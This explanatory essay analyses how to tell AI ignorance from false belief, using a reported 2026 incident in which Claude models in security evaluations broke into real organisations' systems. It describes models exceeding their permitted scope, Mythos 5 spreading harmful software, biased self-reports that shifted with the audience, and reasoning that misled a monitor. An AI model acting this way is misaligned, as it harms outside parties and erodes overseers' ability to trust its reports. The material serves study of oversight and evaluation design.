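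Suppose the assistant says "open" in 90 of 100 runs with nothing added, in 88 when given the café's menu, and in 5 when given the correct hours. Not knowing the hours then explains most of the false answers. If the assistant still says "open" in about 90 runs when given the correct hours, ignorance probably wasn't the reason. This test uses the same logic as making sure the partner sees the boxes being filled before choosing again.

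Adding the fact should change the answer whether the system is ignorant or holds a false belief, so this test can't tell the two apart. To distinguish them, the observer needs to ask neutral questions before adding the fact.

It is also hard to give an assistant a fact without telling it anything else. From a notice about the Monday closure, an assistant can infer that somebody cares whether it gets the hours right. If it had been lying, it might now tell the truth because it expects someone to check, and the observer would wrongly conclude that it had been ignorant. Hints about what overseers want can affect honesty. When Ren and colleagues put an instruction to be honest before each prompt, honesty rose by 12.2% for Llama-2-7B and by 8.8% for Llama-2-13B. The instruction contained no facts about the questions, so new knowledge can't explain the improvement.

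A fact that arrives at just the right moment may also suggest to the assistant that the conversation is a test. Researchers can reduce both problems by putting the fact where the assistant would normally find it, such as on the museum's page. They can also separately vary whether anyone seems to be watching.

An unchanged answer can also mislead. The assistant may not have believed the notice, or may have failed to use it, like the models that answered that Mary didn't know about the mould and then predicted that she would report it. If the answer does change, the fact may already have been in the model's weights, and the notice only a reminder.

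### The tests that reached real organisations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. In an assessment that Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and withdrew part of its earlier explanation.

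In each test, a model had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but was given no limits on where it could search. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, the internet was open, which neither company knew at the time. Once online, the models could see genuine websites, security certificates and, in one incident, the records of hundreds of real users.

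| Model | What it took the targets to be | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulated internet | The session timed out |
| An internal research model | Simulated systems, until it recognised a real company | It stopped the attack |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | It lost access |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines belonging to the exercise | It used up its allowance of text |

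The middle column is based on what the models wrote while working and how they answered questions afterwards. In July, Anthropic took such statements largely at face value. It said that the models had attacked real systems while falsely believing these were part of the exercise, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

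### Whether Mythos 5 was mistaken

The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Mythos 5, which published harmful software that then ran on 15 outside systems. According to the July report, the model reasoned early on that this would be wrong on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026 and it didn't recognise the authorities that vouched for the websites' security. Both the date and the authorities were genuine. A model whose training ended earlier may not recognise recent facts, and so may mistake real evidence for signs of a simulation.

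Missing information doesn't fully explain the mistake, though. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence only three times, in about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the evidence, but interpreted it differently while trying to finish the task.

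The researchers also stopped the record at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged this in about 88% of answers shortly after it committed to its plan, but in only about 15% some 180 actions later. It also admitted possible harm more often when told that no operator would read the answer (27%, against 13% otherwise). Its answers therefore depended partly on who it thought would read them, which is a problem for any method that relies on self-reports.

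Next, the researchers ran a version of the supply-the-fact test. They edited the record to add signs that the internet was real, just before the point where the model committed to its plan, and reran the model. The share of runs in which it said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If the model had acted simply because it didn't know that its surroundings might be real, the added signs should have reduced that second share more.

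When the output included a plainer message, that the system was on the public internet and not a copy, the model never went ahead by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So the model did take into account whether the target was real, but it treated only certainty, not a strong possibility, as a reason to stop. That is hard to defend when the possible harm is serious, because even a small chance of such harm is reason to check before acting.

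In a similar case from its own answers, the model put the chance that a target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2% without any new evidence. In the cases where it had admitted some risk, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time when asked this kind of question, and stopped or limited what it was doing only 7% of the time.

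It's less clear that Mythos 5 was lying. Tools that read its activations detected a "this is real" signal in 44 of the 234 actions where it called its surroundings simulated. Such tools can produce false readings, and Anthropic treats the result as weak. Ward and colleagues' definition of deception also requires an intention to make someone believe something false. The researchers found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The evidence fits biased reasoning better than plain ignorance or a deliberate lie.

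The model's account could still mislead an observer. When one of Anthropic's automatic monitors reviewed the record with the model's written reasoning included, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The monitor had treated the model's mistaken view of the world as true.

### Finding the fact that mattered

The results for Opus 4.7 show why an observer has to choose the right fact to supply. In 89% of its answers to follow-up questions, the model said the target was a real company, so a false belief that it was in a simulation can't explain what it did. But in 75% it also said it was authorised to use the system. The researchers therefore tested evidence about authorisation as well as about whether the company was real. The table shows how often the model went on to act against the company's system.

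| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Did something more serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A record showing an established business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The business record was a useful control because it added realistic detail but little that the model didn't already accept. The notice on the system is the best evidence that the model's view of its authorisation mattered. The operator's message is harder to interpret because it covers what the overseers want as well as what is permitted, and even a model that had known all along that it had no permission might obey a direct order.

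The internal research model stopped when it recognised a company's name, apparently because the name was evidence that the target was real. When the researchers reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when the company name was made up, and always stopped when they wrote into its reasoning that the target was real. The real name therefore made some difference, but the original outcome was lucky. Inserting that text is a stronger intervention than letting the model discover a fact, because the text appeared as the model's own conclusion.

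The timing of a supplied fact also matters. The researchers gave Mythos 5 a reminder to touch only the systems named in its task. It stopped at once in 90% of runs when the reminder came last in its text, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns after the reminder. A fact may therefore seem unimportant only because it was supplied too early.

Simulated tests of newer models have a different weakness, which is that the models can recognise the simulation. Anthropic built a simulation of the incidents, and Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, but only after saying that the setting was a simulation, which this time was correct. Their behaviour in the simulation is therefore uncertain evidence of what they would do to real people.

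All these results come from Anthropic, which made the models. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and has published the Mythos 5 record so that others can check its analysis.

### When not knowing is an excuse

Suppose a nurse gives a patient a drug the patient is allergic to. If the chart lists no allergies and nothing suggests otherwise, the nurse has a good excuse. If the patient is wearing an allergy bracelet and the nurse doesn't look at it, the nurse is at fault for not looking. It is worse if the nurse sees the bracelet but, because the shift is nearly over, decides it must be jewellery.

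Ignorance excuses an action when the person would have acted differently knowing the missing fact and had no good reason to look further. How far someone should look depends on how serious the harm could be, how strong the warning signs are, and how easy it is to check or stop. We can apply the same standard to an AI system without settling whether it deserves blame. A "fault" then means that developers should correct something in how the system handles information.

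At first, all four models had a reasonable excuse for thinking they were in a closed exercise, because their prompts stated that they had no internet access. That excuse weakened as contrary evidence accumulated. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real, even though its plan led it to do things that an exercise was unlikely to require. Its training may partly explain this, since developers train models in many simulated settings and a model may learn to assume a simulation whenever it is unsure. That would make its first guess more understandable, but not its decision to take harmful actions while the question was open.

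The internal research model used about 50,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to investigate the question, and some of what it found was ambiguous. But it labelled only 31% of the evidence as a sign of a real system, while a separate copy that saw the same items one at a time gave that label to 66%. The investigation counts in the model's favour, but doesn't excuse much if the model gave more weight to the result that let it continue the task.

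Opus 4.7 had a different gap in its knowledge. It knew that the company was real, but assumed it had permission because it could reach the company's system and the name matched the fictional target. Whenever the researchers asked who had granted permission, it conceded that its actions were not permitted. It therefore already had the facts it needed to see the problem, but it asked itself that question in only 1.5% of reruns. Its failure was closer to unawareness than to ignorance, though anyone about to break into a real company's system should consider whether they have permission.

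The early version of Opus 4.6 has a somewhat better case. When its target became unreachable, it tried to end the task, and it tried seven more times later, but the command didn't work. It still entered an outside system, and it considered the possibility that the owner had nothing to do with the exercise in only about 1% of its reasoning steps. A working exit might have prevented this. When the researchers offered the internal research model a way to give up without penalty, it gave up in every run within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

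The same standard applies to the people who ran the tests. Anthropic and Irregular didn't know that the internet connection was open, but they could have checked before starting, and the tests were dangerous enough to make checking worthwhile. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the set-up contributed to what the models did. It now asks evaluators to confirm before each evaluation that the system is sealed, and to write limits as instructions instead of descriptions. If a model is told "you do not have internet access" when it does, it has a reason to think that any website it reaches is fake. The instruction "you should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left the connection open.
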